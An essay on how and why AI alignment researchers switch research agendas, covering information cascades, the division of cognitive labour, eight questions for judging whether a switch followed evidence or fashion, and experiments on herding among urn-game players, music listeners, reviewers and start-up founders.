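Even if all the researchers in a field had the same evidence and interpreted it correctly, the field could still do badly if they all acted on it in the same way. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, discussed the phlogiston theory, an early account of burning that almost every European chemist favoured in the 1770s but that had been abandoned by 1804. A passage quoted in the forum post *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"* describes a hypothetical case in which the evidence supported phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier on 23 April 1787 reversed the figures. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, the whole profession would change sides as soon as the news arrived. Each chemist would be responding to evidence, but nobody would be working on a theory with a 49% chance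 of being true.

A field can lower its chance of success when everyone chooses the most promising agenda. Suppose exactly one of two agendas can work, A with probability 51% and B with probability 49%, and each person on the workable agenda has an independent 10% chance of solving the problem. If 20 researchers all choose A, the field has a 45% chance of a solution. If ten choose each agenda, it has a 65% chance. The tenth person on B is right to work on the agenda she thinks less likely to succeed, because she adds more to the field's chance there than she would as the eleventh person on A.

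Kitcher called this spread of researchers over rival approaches the division of cognitive labour, and he argued that selfish motives could help to produce it. Suppose the 20 researchers care only about credit, and each person on the successful agenda is equally likely to get all of it. If everyone works on A, each has about a 2% chance of getting the credit. Someone who moved alone to B would have a nearly 5% chance, so people would move until there were ten on each. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens similarly defended the scientific custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, as a way of distributing effort across research programmes for society's benefit.

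The desire for prestige can spread researchers out or crowd them together, depending on what earns it. It draws them to neglected agendas when credit comes from solving a problem, and away from those agendas when credit comes from working on an admired topic. The second kind of credit probably matters more in alignment, where nobody can yet show that they have solved the main problem. According to *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, researchers respond to grants, prizes and prestige as well as to what they discover and learn from others, and this combination appears to coordinate them without any plan.

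A field can benefit from researchers who follow others, provided that some don't. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) describes a simulation in which scientists explored a range of approaches. Some were followers, and others were mavericks who avoided approaches that had already been tried. The mavericks made the followers more productive, and a mixture of the two was ideal for many kinds of research.

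### How sharing results can end a search too soon

Cascades happen because people see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them. Publishing the evidence might help, but Zollman found in a simulation published in 2007 that a community could sometimes be more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results.

His simulated scientists choose between an established method that works half the time and a new one that works either slightly more or slightly less often. In each round, those who favour the new method try it many times and share the results with their contacts. Everyone then updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Those who favour the old method produce no information about the new one, so if everyone comes to favour the old method when the new one is better, testing stops and nobody discovers the mistake.

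When all the scientists are in contact, an unlucky run of results can lead the whole community to drop a better new method at once. When they form a ring and each is in contact with only two neighbours, the unlucky results reach few people. Others continue to test the new method, and their later results can bring back those who doubted it. The fully connected community therefore decides faster but makes more mistakes.

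Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the simulation with a much wider range of settings and found that poor communication helps in only a small part of that range. Zollman had set the better method's success rate at 50.1%, against 50% for the old one. With ten scientists each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger communities also gained less from the ring. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected community reached the right answer 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring was right every time but took 1,977 rounds.

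In the model, less contact between scientists helped when the community was small, each round produced little data and the methods were hard to tell apart. Alignment seems quite similar, since each agenda has few people and their results are hard to interpret. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities resemble which model, and related models give different answers. In one, scientists who often try the method they think is worse do better when everyone is in contact.

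They also pointed out that it would be odd to restrict information where good information is scarce. The field would do better to have a few stubborn people who keep testing an unpopular method, or to require a certain amount of data before dismissing one. This is another reason to keep one person on the old method when a team pivots. Publishing everyone's results can correct a cascade, but not a mistaken consensus once nobody is producing new results on the rejected method.

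### What is reasonable for one person and bad for the rest

Chloe was right to follow Ana and Ben, because copying them gave her a 63% chance of choosing the better agenda, compared with 60% if she had followed her own impression. But if she had followed her own impression and everyone had known it, Dev could have used her choice as evidence, and his chance of being right would have risen from 63% to 66%. Everyone after him would have done at least as well, so her loss of three percentage points would have given each later researcher a gain of three or more. When people join the crowd, they harm those who choose after them, which Banerjee called a "herd externality".

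The same can be true of leaving an agenda. It may be sensible for each of the last few people on it to move, since they have fewer colleagues to work with and worse job prospects. But once they have all left, the field no longer gets the results that might have shown the agenda's value. Zollman's review describes exploration as a public good, because the explorer takes the risk of trying what may be the worse option while everyone benefits from finding out. Individuals left to themselves may therefore explore too little.

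Conversely, a researcher might move to a neglected agenda because she overrates her own ideas or wants to be famous for founding something, and still improve how the field spreads its effort across agendas. Judging whether her reasons were good is therefore a different task from judging whether the field is better off.

### Deferring to others in alignment

In an online debate among alignment researchers about how much to defer to others rather than form their own views, one participant thought it would be a mistake for absolutely everyone to develop an alignment strategy from scratch. As a compromise, he uses his own view of the problem to narrow the agendas to those he finds plausible, and is then much more willing to defer when choosing among them. He also thought that someone who has worked on a direction for years without persuading anyone to join should take this as some evidence that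 it isn't very productive.

The strength of that evidence depends on why people refused. If 20 researchers each examined the direction and found a flaw, their refusals are strong evidence against it. If they refused because two prominent people were unimpressed, their refusals should count as only two opinions.

Others in the debate worried that when nobody can tell good alignment research from bad by its results, the field may judge research by whether high-status researchers approve of it. People then gain status by producing the kind of research that wins approval and agreeing with those who already have status. Each new generation of judges seems to confirm the standard, but they became judges by meeting it. One suggested remedy was to have assessors compare anonymised proposals point by point, so that they couldn't rely on names. This would remove one social signal, though the assessors'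 taste might still come from the same few people.

Researchers who think independently and then defer to others can avoid much of the harm of a cascade if they also publish their own conclusion. Chloe could join agenda A and write that her own reading had favoured B. She would keep her 63% chance of being right, and Dev would still learn what she had seen.

### When peers' choices deserve weight

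Whether colleagues changed their minds independently matters more than how many did. The easiest way to check is to ask each of them what changed their mind, ideally before they have heard one another's answers. Bikhchandani et al. similarly suggested that a patient who wants a second opinion might withhold the first from the second doctor.

A colleague's choice is also stronger evidence if she has seen results that the observer hasn't. A researcher inside a company may know of unpublished experiments that she can't describe, and her leaving an agenda may be the only public sign of them. A newcomer should usually give such choices a lot of weight. An observer who has read everything his colleague has read learns only how she interpreted it, which is useful if she has a good record but may not be otherwise.

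Following another researcher's choice of agenda makes sense only if both researchers' goals are similar enough for the same reasons to apply. A company team might drop an agenda because it won't help with the next product, and a doctoral student might drop one because it won't produce a thesis in time. Neither choice is much evidence about whether the agenda could help to control far more capable systems. Even a colleague with the same goals may avoid an agenda because enough people already work on it, which doesn't mean he doubts its merits.

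Giving something up to work on an agenda is usually stronger evidence that it is promising than praising it is. Suppose that 90% of researchers would praise a new agenda if it was promising and 80% would if it wasn't. Hearing one of them praise it should raise a 50% estimate that it is promising only to 53%. If 30% would leave a funded project to join a promising agenda and 10% would leave one to join an unpromising agenda, seeing a researcher do so should raise the same 50% estimate to 75%. Her leaving is evidence that she believes in the agenda, but she may have got that belief from the same report as everyone else, so Tomas would still need to ask her what she had seen.

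## Questions that separate the two kinds of switch

Nearly all researchers who change agenda will say they followed the evidence if asked, and most will mean it, so narrower questions get more informative answers. The eight below work best together because each can mislead on its own. The example of Nadia, an invented researcher, shows how the answers can conflict.

Nadia and her two colleagues had spent two years on debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They hoped debate would let people supervise systems more knowledgeable than themselves. In January Nadia wrote in the team's notes that they should "reconsider" if debates did not clearly help judges by April. In March they tested judges on questions about short articles. Judges who read a debate were right 71% of the time, and judges who read a single system's answer and reasons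 were right 70% of the time. In April a large funder announced grants for monitoring, which means checking an AI system's written reasoning for signs of harmful plans. Two of Nadia's friends took up monitoring that month, and in May she moved her whole team to it.

### Which dated result or change of fact prompted the move?

Someone who left because of evidence should be able to name it, and others can then check that it came before the decision. People who followed the crowd are more likely to say that the field has moved on, or to cite a later result. Nadia can name the March test, which came a month before the grants.

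Good reasons for switching don't always have a single date, though. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its pivot took place over a year, and cited both the growing abilities of AI models and disappointment with the field's progress. A researcher may also use a dated result as an excuse, so it helps to know when they first took a step towards leaving, such as asking about a job.

### How much likelier was that result if the agenda was failing than if it was sound?

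Ruth's one failed test was weak evidence because even a major advance would have failed it half the time. A result may justify a switch by itself if it was much more likely under a failing agenda than under a sound one. If it was about equally likely under both, something else must explain the switch.

People may neglect half of this comparison. *From is to ought, and back* describes an experimental task with two equally likely diagnoses, in which participants learn that, say, 65% of patients with the first diagnosis have a certain symptom. To interpret the symptom, they need to know how common it is among patients with the second. Doherty and colleagues reported that participants instead asked how common a different symptom was among patients with the first diagnosis. Crupi and colleagues later objected that calling this choice a mistake misapplied the rules of probability, so the participants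 may not have been reasoning badly. Still, a researcher who asks only whether a failing agenda would produce her result, and not whether a sound one would too, can't tell how much the result means.

Nadia thinks a near-tie was 80% likely if debate was failing and 50% likely if it was sound, because judges hardly needed help with such short articles. If she was 50% confident beforehand that debate was sound, the test should have lowered her confidence to about 38%. That is a weak reason to move three people. She also guessed these figures after the test, and a researcher keener to leave could have called the same test decisive.

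### Did you write down a stopping condition beforehand?

A stopping condition is a result or date, fixed in advance, at which a researcher will reduce or end work on an agenda. If she wrote it before the new agenda became popular, that popularity can't have influenced it, so her leaving when the condition is met needs no social explanation. If she switches without having set a stopping condition, that is only weak evidence that she was following fashion, since people can respond sensibly to results they never planned for.

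Researchers' stated conditions for dropping an agenda are often too vague to show whether a later switch was driven by evidence. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* set out an agenda in July 2023 for studying how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The agenda depended on enough of this structure appearing in phase transitions, which are sudden shifts in how the network is organised. The plan said the agenda could fail if these transitions were too infrequent, too frequent, too large or too isolated from one another to be useful. The researchers expected six months of checks to show whether the approach was viable. The plan was unusually candid, but it gave no figure for "too infrequent" and included no promise to stop.

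In February 2024 Timaeus, an organisation founded to pursue this work, reported being substantially more confident in the agenda. It had found transitions in small networks, including a language model with 3 million parameters. The transitions were not necessarily fast in training steps, so Timaeus had started calling them "developmental stages". This may have been a sensible refinement, since the transitions were still consistent with the mathematical theory behind the agenda. But without a threshold from 2023, nobody can say whether the results passed the original test or the test had changed.

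People may not follow even a clear condition they chose themselves. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports experiments in which senior executives decided whether to abandon failing products. The executives showed a strong bias towards continuing, and committing at launch to a rule of their own choosing did little to reduce it. Committing to a predetermined rule helped more, and bringing in a new person to make the decision helped slightly more than that, but neither removed the bias completely. These experiments studied people who stay too long, whereas a researcher drawn to a popular agenda may leave too early, and a new decision-maker could be just as open to fashion.

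Nadia did write a condition, but she put no number on "clearly", and "reconsider" didn't commit her to anything.

### Would you have moved had nobody else done so?

The writer Julia Galef recommends a similar "conformity test". According to Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset*, people taking the test ask themselves whether they would hold the same opinion if those around them did not share it. If a researcher correctly answers "yes", her other reasons were enough, while a "no" means that other people's moves made the difference. Following them may still have been reasonable if they had seen results that she hadn't.

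People are poor at answering this about themselves. For *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, Nolan, Schultz and colleagues surveyed 810 Californians by telephone about saving energy. Respondents rated other people's efforts as the least important of four reasons for their own. Yet their own efforts correlated at 0.45 with how often they thought their neighbours saved energy, compared with 0.06 for the belief that saving energy protected the environment and 0.03 for the belief that it saved money. The 0.45 correlation could arise because people assume their neighbours resemble them, but in a follow-up field experiment, messages about other people's behaviour changed what households did more than messages giving other reasons. People again rated the messages about others' behaviour as the least motivating.

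Pronin, Berger and Molouki (2007), in *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep*, found in five studies that people thought themselves less conformist than others. In one, 44 Princeton students compared themselves with the average student on 16 kinds of social influence. Their mean rating was 3.69 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant "the same". This gap is small, and Plowman (2025), in *Do People Really Think They Are Alone In A Crowd Of Sheep?*, questioned whether findings from so few students at a prestigious university would apply more widely. Pronin and colleagues' explanation is still useful. They suggest that people judge their own conformity mainly by their thoughts, but give more weight to behaviour when judging other people's conformity.

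A researcher can correct for this by looking at her own behaviour as an outsider would. Nadia believes she would have moved anyway, but she had arranged to test judges on harder articles in May and cancelled the test the week after her friends moved.

### Do you hold the new agenda to the standard that the old one failed, and does it serve the same goal?

If a researcher drops one method because it didn't beat a baseline and adopts another that nobody has compared with a baseline, the failed comparison can't fully explain the switch.

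People can change their standards without noticing. In three studies in *Constructed Criteria*, participants chose between men and women for jobs associated with one gender. They decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the favoured gender happened to have, rather than rating the men and women as having different strengths. When participants committed to criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared. A researcher could similarly give most weight to rigour when judging her old agenda and to originality when judging her new one.

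One way to notice this is to apply Galef's "selective skeptic test" and ask how credible the same evidence would seem if it supported the other side. If a test of monitoring had ended in a near-tie, Nadia might well have said the articles were too easy.

A new agenda has had less time to produce results, so it is fairer to require it to pass the same kind of test as the old one by a stated date. A different goal isn't necessarily a bad sign, since a researcher may have good reason to think the old goal was unattainable or unnecessary. But she should say that the goal has changed, because she can no longer justify the move merely as a better way to reach the old one.

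Nadia hasn't compared monitoring with a simpler method, such as checking only what the AI system does. Her goal has also shifted. Debate was supposed to help people judge answers they couldn't check themselves, whereas monitoring is meant to catch harmful plans. She calls both "supervision", which makes the change easy to miss.

### Did effort fall in proportion to the evidence, or all at once?

A weak result usually justifies a small change, such as another test, while a decisive one can justify leaving immediately. If a team abandons an agenda completely after a weak result, something else probably contributed. The team could instead investigate the doubt further before deciding. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset* (2022) describes how Charles Darwin spent two years investigating an objection to his theory and arrived at his account of sexual selection, in which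 a trait that hinders survival can still spread if it attracts enough mates.

This is probably the least reliable of the eight questions for judging one person. A weak result can be the last of several that together persuade someone to leave, and some people can't divide their time between two agendas. The question is more useful for judging a field. Researchers begin with different estimates, so the same results should persuade them to leave at different times. If 30 people leave in the same month after a minor result, they are probably reacting to one another. They may still have good reason to leave if they joined through an information cascade, in which people follow earlier choices rather than their own evidence, because a little new evidence can justify reversing such a choice.

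Nadia moved all three people at once. A team that small is hard to split, but one person could have stayed for a few weeks to test the harder articles.

### What would bring you back?

A researcher who left an agenda because of evidence can usually describe a result that would persuade her to return. If she would return only when the topic became popular again, she was probably responding to its popularity when she left. Saying that nothing would bring her back can be a good answer if someone has proved that the method can't work, or if the agenda has achieved its aim.

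The two kinds of switch are easiest to tell apart when an agenda depends on a precise claim. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a formal version of the idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics should have an explanation, so that researchers can "at least ask whether or not it's true". Someone who dropped work based on this conjecture because of a counterexample would have reason to resume it if the counterexample turned out to be wrong.

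A researcher may also be waiting for circumstances to change. Google DeepMind's team considers it extremely important to detect deception in AI models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. But the team finds the problem hard to study productively for now because it is so unsure what those models will be like. Their arrival would be a natural reason to return to the problem.

However, a researcher can easily name a condition that is unlikely to be met. The condition may also depend on experiments that stopped when everyone left. Nadia says she would return if debates helped judges with articles that they found hard to assess alone. This is a specific and sensible answer, but she cancelled the test that would show whether debates help in this way.

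### Did the move cost or gain you standing and money?

A researcher who gives up money or standing to switch probably didn't switch to get them. If she gains them, her motive remains unclear, because funders respond to evidence too. Whether she gained or lost depends on what she would have had by staying. If her old grant was about to end, switching at the same salary was a gain.

Some people enjoy being contrarian, so a researcher who makes sacrifices to switch agendas isn't necessarily responding to evidence. People who abandon a failing plan may also lose others' trust. The Decision Lab's *Why do people support their past ideas* cites a 2022 paper by Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, *Staying the course: Decision makers who escalate commitment are trusted and trustworthy*. Escalating commitment means putting more into a course that is going badly. If researchers judge one another in this way,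 someone who leaves a failing agenda may lose her colleagues' trust even if her funding doesn't change.

Nadia gained a two-year grant, and her old one had only six months left.

### When evidence and fashion point the same way

Counting Nadia's answers for and against her is a poor way to judge her move, because some matter more than others. Most importantly, her evidence was too weak to justify the move. The March test justified doubting debate and running a harder test, and the grant and her friends' choices probably explain the rest. Her move seems to have needed both the bad result and monitoring's popularity, because she had turned down money for monitoring the previous autumn, when she had no bad result for debate.

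An event is overdetermined when two or more causes would each have been enough to produce it, as when two stones hit a window at the same moment. Suppose Nadia had run the harder test, debate had failed badly, and the new grants were generous enough that she would have moved for them alone. She could truthfully say she would have moved without the money, and a critic could truthfully say she would have moved without the failed test. Neither statement would show that the money or the failed test had no influence.

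In that case, the evidence would have justified the switch whatever Nadia's motive was. Her motive would still matter to someone trying to predict her next move, and the best guide to that is how she behaved earlier, when the evidence and the money favoured different agendas.

### Why a poor motive does not discredit the new agenda

Even if Nadia moved to monitoring only for the grant, it would catch just as many harmful plans. Rejecting an idea because of where it came from, or why someone adopted it, is the genetic fallacy. A critic who thinks monitoring is a poor agenda needs evidence about monitoring itself.

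Motives matter to people who treated the move as evidence. If a colleague became more confident in monitoring because Nadia joined it, then learns she did so for the money, he should return to his earlier estimate but has no reason to go lower. Similarly, a pivot that was careful and required sacrifices can still lead to an agenda that fails.

### Records that a clever switcher cannot rewrite

Records that a researcher made before switching are a better basis for answering the eight questions than explanations she composes afterward. An intelligent person can later find a respectable answer to every question by choosing a convenient result, exaggerating its strength and deciding that her goal had always been broad. She may sincerely believe these answers.

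A decision log is a dated record of choices and the reasons for them. A useful entry includes the options, the researcher's estimates, what would change her mind and which of her peers have recently switched. In January, for example, Nadia could have written that she gave debate a 50% chance. She could have added that if it improved judges' accuracy by less than five percentage points in March, one person would test harder articles until the end of June before anyone switched. In May, it would have been obvious from this entry that she was leaving early.

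Before running a test, a researcher can write down how likely each outcome would be if the agenda were sound, and how likely if it were failing. These forecasts fix how strongly each outcome will count as evidence before anyone knows the result. If a supporter and a sceptic both make them and find that the test can't settle their disagreement, they can design a better one. With such forecasts, Nadia might have realised in February that short articles would probably produce a near-tie whether the agenda was sound or failing.

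Time-boxing means setting a fixed period for exploring an idea. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction shows promise, and to drop it if it doesn't. The team recommends setting the length in advance and reviewing the work when the time is up, ideally with someone from outside the project. By then the researcher should have found a proxy task that shows her insight is useful. If she hasn't but wants to continue, she should extend only once, for another fixed period.

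Two weeks is too short for some work, such as developing new kinds of network, and the DeepMind team says the limit should vary. A project supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic went on for a month or two without a clear goal before the researchers found a pattern in a model's internal activity connected with the model's role as an assistant. The DeepMind team accepts that strict limits matter less for a group with Lindsey's judgment and early access to new models. It also applies the limit to a single approach, so a researcher whose time runs out may try another on the same problem. One failed approach is little reason to leave an agenda, though a long run of failures might justify it.

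A time limit leaves some room for rationalisation, because the team lets researchers choose the proxy task, and so the pass mark, after they have seen what they found. A researcher who keeps a log can also write vague entries or show people only the flattering ones. She can guard against this by giving a dated copy to someone outside the team and letting that person decide whether she has met her condition. Sometimes she will be right to depart from that condition because something unexpected has happened, but she should write down why before she acts. A log also helps later readers avoid outcome bias by recording what she knew at the time.

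### What outsiders can answer

Outsiders can answer some of the eight questions from public sources, but for others they depend on what the switcher tells them.

| Question | What an outsider can check | What only the switcher can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting result | Dates of publications and announcements | When she began to think of leaving |
| Strength of the result | The test's design and baseline | Unpublished runs and known bugs |
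| Stopping condition | Any condition she published | Private notes |
| Moving alone | Who moved before her | Her own view, which may be wrong |
| Standard and goal | Claims and tests in old and new papers | Comparisons she never published |
| Fall in effort | Papers and staff pages, often months late | How the team spent its time |
| Reason to return | Whether she returns when it arises | What the reason is |
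| Standing and money | Public grants and job titles | Offers she declined |

An informed outsider may judge the strength of a result better than the switcher, because the outsider has less at stake. Outsiders can often tell whether the published evidence justified a move, even when they can't tell what caused it. A reader of Nadia's paper could see that a one-point difference on short articles was a poor reason to abandon debate, but wouldn't know about the test she cancelled unless she told them.

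## Experiments on imitation and on testing one's own ideas

Nadia believes she would have taken up monitoring even if her friends hadn't, but nobody can rerun that spring to check. For other choices, experimenters can approximate a rerun by showing some people what others chose and hiding it from the rest. They can also teach some people to test their own ideas and see whether they abandon more ideas than people who weren't taught.

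### Guessing which urn

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory of cascades in a game with paid volunteers. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark and one light. The experimenters rolled a die to pick an urn. Six players then took turns to draw a ball, put it back and guess which urn it came from. Everyone heard each guess, but only the player who drew the ball saw it. A correct guess earned $2.

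A player who hears two guesses of the light urn and then draws a dark ball is in the same position as Chloe when she followed Ana and Ben, and should also guess the light urn. Players often did, and cascades formed in roughly 70% of the rounds where the early guesses made one possible. Some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn.

Weizsäcker (2010) pooled the data from many such experiments and found that people follow others too rarely when following is the better choice. For each situation, he estimated how often a player would have been right to go against their own draw. Where going against it was the better choice, players did so only 44% of the time. They should have switched as soon as the chance of being right by switching passed 50%, but half of them did so only when it reached about 68%.

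Weizsäcker's figures probably exaggerate the mistake. In a comment with the same title as his paper, *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected that he had estimated the odds partly from the draws that happened to occur, whereas the players knew the true chances. They simulated players who understood the evidence correctly but sometimes slipped. When these players should have followed others, Weizsäcker's method scored them as choosing correctly 61% of the time, compared with 88% using the true chances.

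The three then applied the corrected method to 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, nearly all from the same experiments. The share of decisions in which players followed others when that was the better guide rose from 44% to 60%, and the point at which half the players went against their own draw fell from 68% to 61%. Players still leaned towards their own evidence, which they followed 92% of the time when it was the better guide. Their mistakes cost them fairly little, though. They earned 87% of what the best choices would have brought them when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have trusted themselves.

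Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also mention an experiment of their own, with almost 20,000 decisions, in which players' bias towards their own draw nearly disappeared. They presented it as evidence of naïve herding, or treating every earlier guess as if it revealed what that player had drawn. One person could make both mistakes, giving too little weight to the first two colleagues who choose an agenda and too much to the fiftieth.

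A researcher who joined a crowd has not necessarily suppressed her own evidence. In most of these games, people erred by relying too heavily on their own evidence, which at least kept it visible to those who chose after them.

Tomas's case is different because he had no result of his own, whereas every player had a ball to look at. He would therefore discard no evidence by following others. The games also paid players only for being right, so they don't measure how much reputation influences people's choices.

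### Songs with download counts

People can also converge on a popular option without giving up a belief, if popularity affects what they look at first. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a site for teenagers. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the experiment ran the same market eight times from the same starting point.

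The download counts made success more unequal, with a wider gap between hits and flops in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts. They also made success harder to predict. A song's share of downloads differed more from one world to another than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. Within any single world, the most downloaded song would still have looked like an obvious hit in hindsight.

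In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid, and both effects grew. Convenience may explain part of that growth, since people click on what is at the top.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who couldn't see how often others had downloaded it. Among people who could, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. If research agendas behaved like songs, popularity would help tell the very good from the very bad but would be a poor guide to the many in between.

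In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the experimenters inverted the songs' popularity ranking. Most songs' actual popularity then moved towards the false ranking, although the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole.

These results are compatible with the urn games, where a player has evidence from her own ball before she considers other players' choices. Visitors to the music site saw the counts before hearing any songs, so the counts could influence which songs they played even if they then judged each song for themselves. Similarly, a newcomer to alignment who reads the most discussed agendas first may judge them fairly but never read the others.

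Brief exposure to a paper may affect whom scientists cite. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) compared researchers who opened an invitation to review a paper and then declined with researchers who ignored the invitation. The two groups had previously cited the paper's corresponding author at similar rates. Afterwards, those who opened the invitation cited that author more, though they had typically seen little beyond a title and abstract. Opening the invitation was not randomly assigned, so those who did may already have been getting interested in the topic.

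An experiment in which AI agents chose research papers comes closer to the choice of an agenda. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) used ten communities of 100 agents, which all ran on the same language model and chose papers one after another. In five communities, agents could see earlier choices, and attention could narrow even though every agent received every abstract. In twenty smaller communities, the experimenters gave randomly chosen papers a head start, which redirected later choices towards them. The agents can't have chosen these papers because they missed the others, so popularity must have affected the choice itself. Whether human researchers would respond as strongly is unknown.

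### Reviewers who see one another's scores

The closest experiments on human experts involve people who review grant proposals and papers. There are few of these, and Boudreau notes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that there has been little causal research on scientific evaluation.

In one experiment, 247 academics at seven US medical schools scored research proposals and then saw scores attributed to other experts, which the experimenters had actually set at random above or below each reviewer's own. According to Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, 47.1% of reviewers changed their rating, while nobody did in a control group that could revise without seeing other scores.

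A reviewer who learns that a competent colleague disagrees should usually move somewhat toward the colleague's view, so changing a score is not a fault in itself. It is more worrying that reviewers responded much the same whether or not the other scores supposedly came from the relevant discipline, because experts ought to care who disagrees with them. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes two similar experiments, with 369 evaluators and 97 projects, that also found no measurable effect from how close the other evaluators' expertise was to the reviewer's own.

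Evidence from machine-learning conferences is mixed. *The Review Lottery* (2026) cites a large randomised trial that found no sign of reviewers herding towards whoever opens the discussion of a paper. It also reports that disagreement between reviewers' scores falls by 9% to 10% after authors reply to their reviews at ICLR, a leading conference. But *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) points out that there was no control group of reviewers who hadn't seen the other reviews. Scores could also converge because organisers often ask reviewers to reach a consensus, or because a good reply from the authors persuades several reviewers at once.

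Prestige can also influence reviewers. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) lists earlier studies in which reviewers favoured well-known authors when they could see the names, though the randomised trials among them covered only a few hundred papers.

None of these reviewers was deciding what to work on. A reviewer can change a score in seconds and loses nothing if the change is a mistake, so people may yield more easily when scoring than when choosing work that will take two years.

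### Founders taught to test their ideas

Much like Ruth, founders of new companies can continue with an idea, move to another or stop. Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision making*, gave 116 Italian start-ups ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether an idea was feasible. They taught about half the founders to predict how their idea would perform and to test those predictions rigorously. The rest followed their intuitions.

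Innovation Growth Lab's database of such trials records that 40% of the founders taught to test their ideas gave up within nine months, compared with 35% of the others. It also records that 49% of the trained founders and 21% of the others pivoted at least once. The 49% figure is uncertain, because Gambardella's 2018 slides, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making*, show 26 pivots among the 59 trained firms, or at most 44%. With either figure, the trained founders pivoted about twice as often.

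In *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (2024), Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues combined this trial with three new ones in Milan, Turin and London, for a total of 759 firms. Both groups learned the same business tools from the same instructors, but only the treatment group had to set out a theory of why the business would work, derive predictions from it and test them. One founder who sold electronics believed customers wanted solutions and didn't care about specifications. He advertised some memory cards as the right ones for particular devices, and they sold much better than the other cards.

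Research assistants telephoned the founders about every four weeks for up to 16 months. They recorded whether each firm had ended its project, how much revenue it had earned and how often it had made a radical pivot, meaning a major change in what it offered or to whom.

| Outcome | Share of all 759 firms | Effect of the training, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ended the project | 34% | +9.8 |
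| Never pivoted | 59% | no clear effect |
| Pivoted once | 24% | +8.3 |
| Pivoted twice | 11% | no clear effect |
| Pivoted more than twice | 6% | −3.7 |

Trained founders also stopped nearly three weeks earlier on average. They earned about €7,000 more, but this result is fragile because many firms earned nothing, one earned almost €1.5 million, and only the Turin trial showed a clear gain on its own.

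Camuffo and colleagues explain the pattern of pivots with a decision rule. After testing an idea, a founder commits to it if its chance of success is above her threshold. If it isn't, she pivots if she expects the next idea to clear the threshold, and otherwise she quits. For example, a trained founder with a threshold of 50% might rank three ideas beforehand at 70%, 55% and 35%. If tests lower the first to 30%, she pivots to the second. If tests then lower the second to 40%, she quits after one pivot, because the third is also below her threshold. A founder who hasn't ranked her ideas, and expects 55% from every new one, will pivot each time a test goes badly.

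Training may also make founders more doubtful and so raise the threshold. At a threshold of 60%, the trained founder would have quit without pivoting, which would explain the extra projects that ended.

This is why a moderate number of pivots is informative. A founder who never pivots may have had a good first idea, or may never have run a test that could go badly. A founder who pivots five times has apparently learned little from each failure about where to look next. Among the trained firms that pivoted, those that pivoted once performed better than those that pivoted repeatedly. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial, because firms weren't randomly assigned a number of pivots, and those with worse ideas may have needed more.

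The explanation also came after the results. The first trial found more pivots among trained founders. The working-paper version of the larger study, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported fewer pivots among them, and the published version found no clear effect on the total number but a shift towards pivoting once. The evidence for a rise in abandoned projects is stronger, since the effect was in the same direction in all four trials.

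Nobody knows whether the abandoned projects would have failed. The researchers count quitting as a benefit because most new companies fail, and Gambardella cites a US failure rate of 84.4% within seven years. He also shows that better tests should reduce quitting when most ideas are good, because they would stop people from giving up too soon. Careful testing in alignment could therefore lead to fewer pivots, depending on how many agendas are worth continuing.

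### Slower answers and no agreed score

The founder with the memory cards only had to watch his sales to see whether his idea worked. An alignment researcher can test an idea on a proxy task nearly as fast, but may not learn for years whether success there carries over to far more capable systems. Alignment therefore has no close equivalent to the founders' revenue gains. Researchers can still adopt the habit of predicting a result before testing for it, because this requires only a test that could go badly. The trials didn't examine whether the habit also makes people less likely to follow fashion, because they never varied what founders saw their peers doing.

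Slow feedback also limits what researchers can learn about when to trust one another. Urn players make the same kind of choice round after round and know exactly how reliable a ball is as evidence. A researcher may choose an agenda only a few times in her career and never learn how good her first impressions are. She could give her colleagues' views too little weight or too much, and we can't predict which from the urn games.

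Experts don't agree on a score either. *The Review Lottery* recounts two experiments at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers in 2014 and on 23% of 882 in 2021. Each committee accepted only around half of the papers the other accepted. The promise of an unfinished agenda is presumably harder to judge than a finished paper. This noise is another reason to collect judgments independently.

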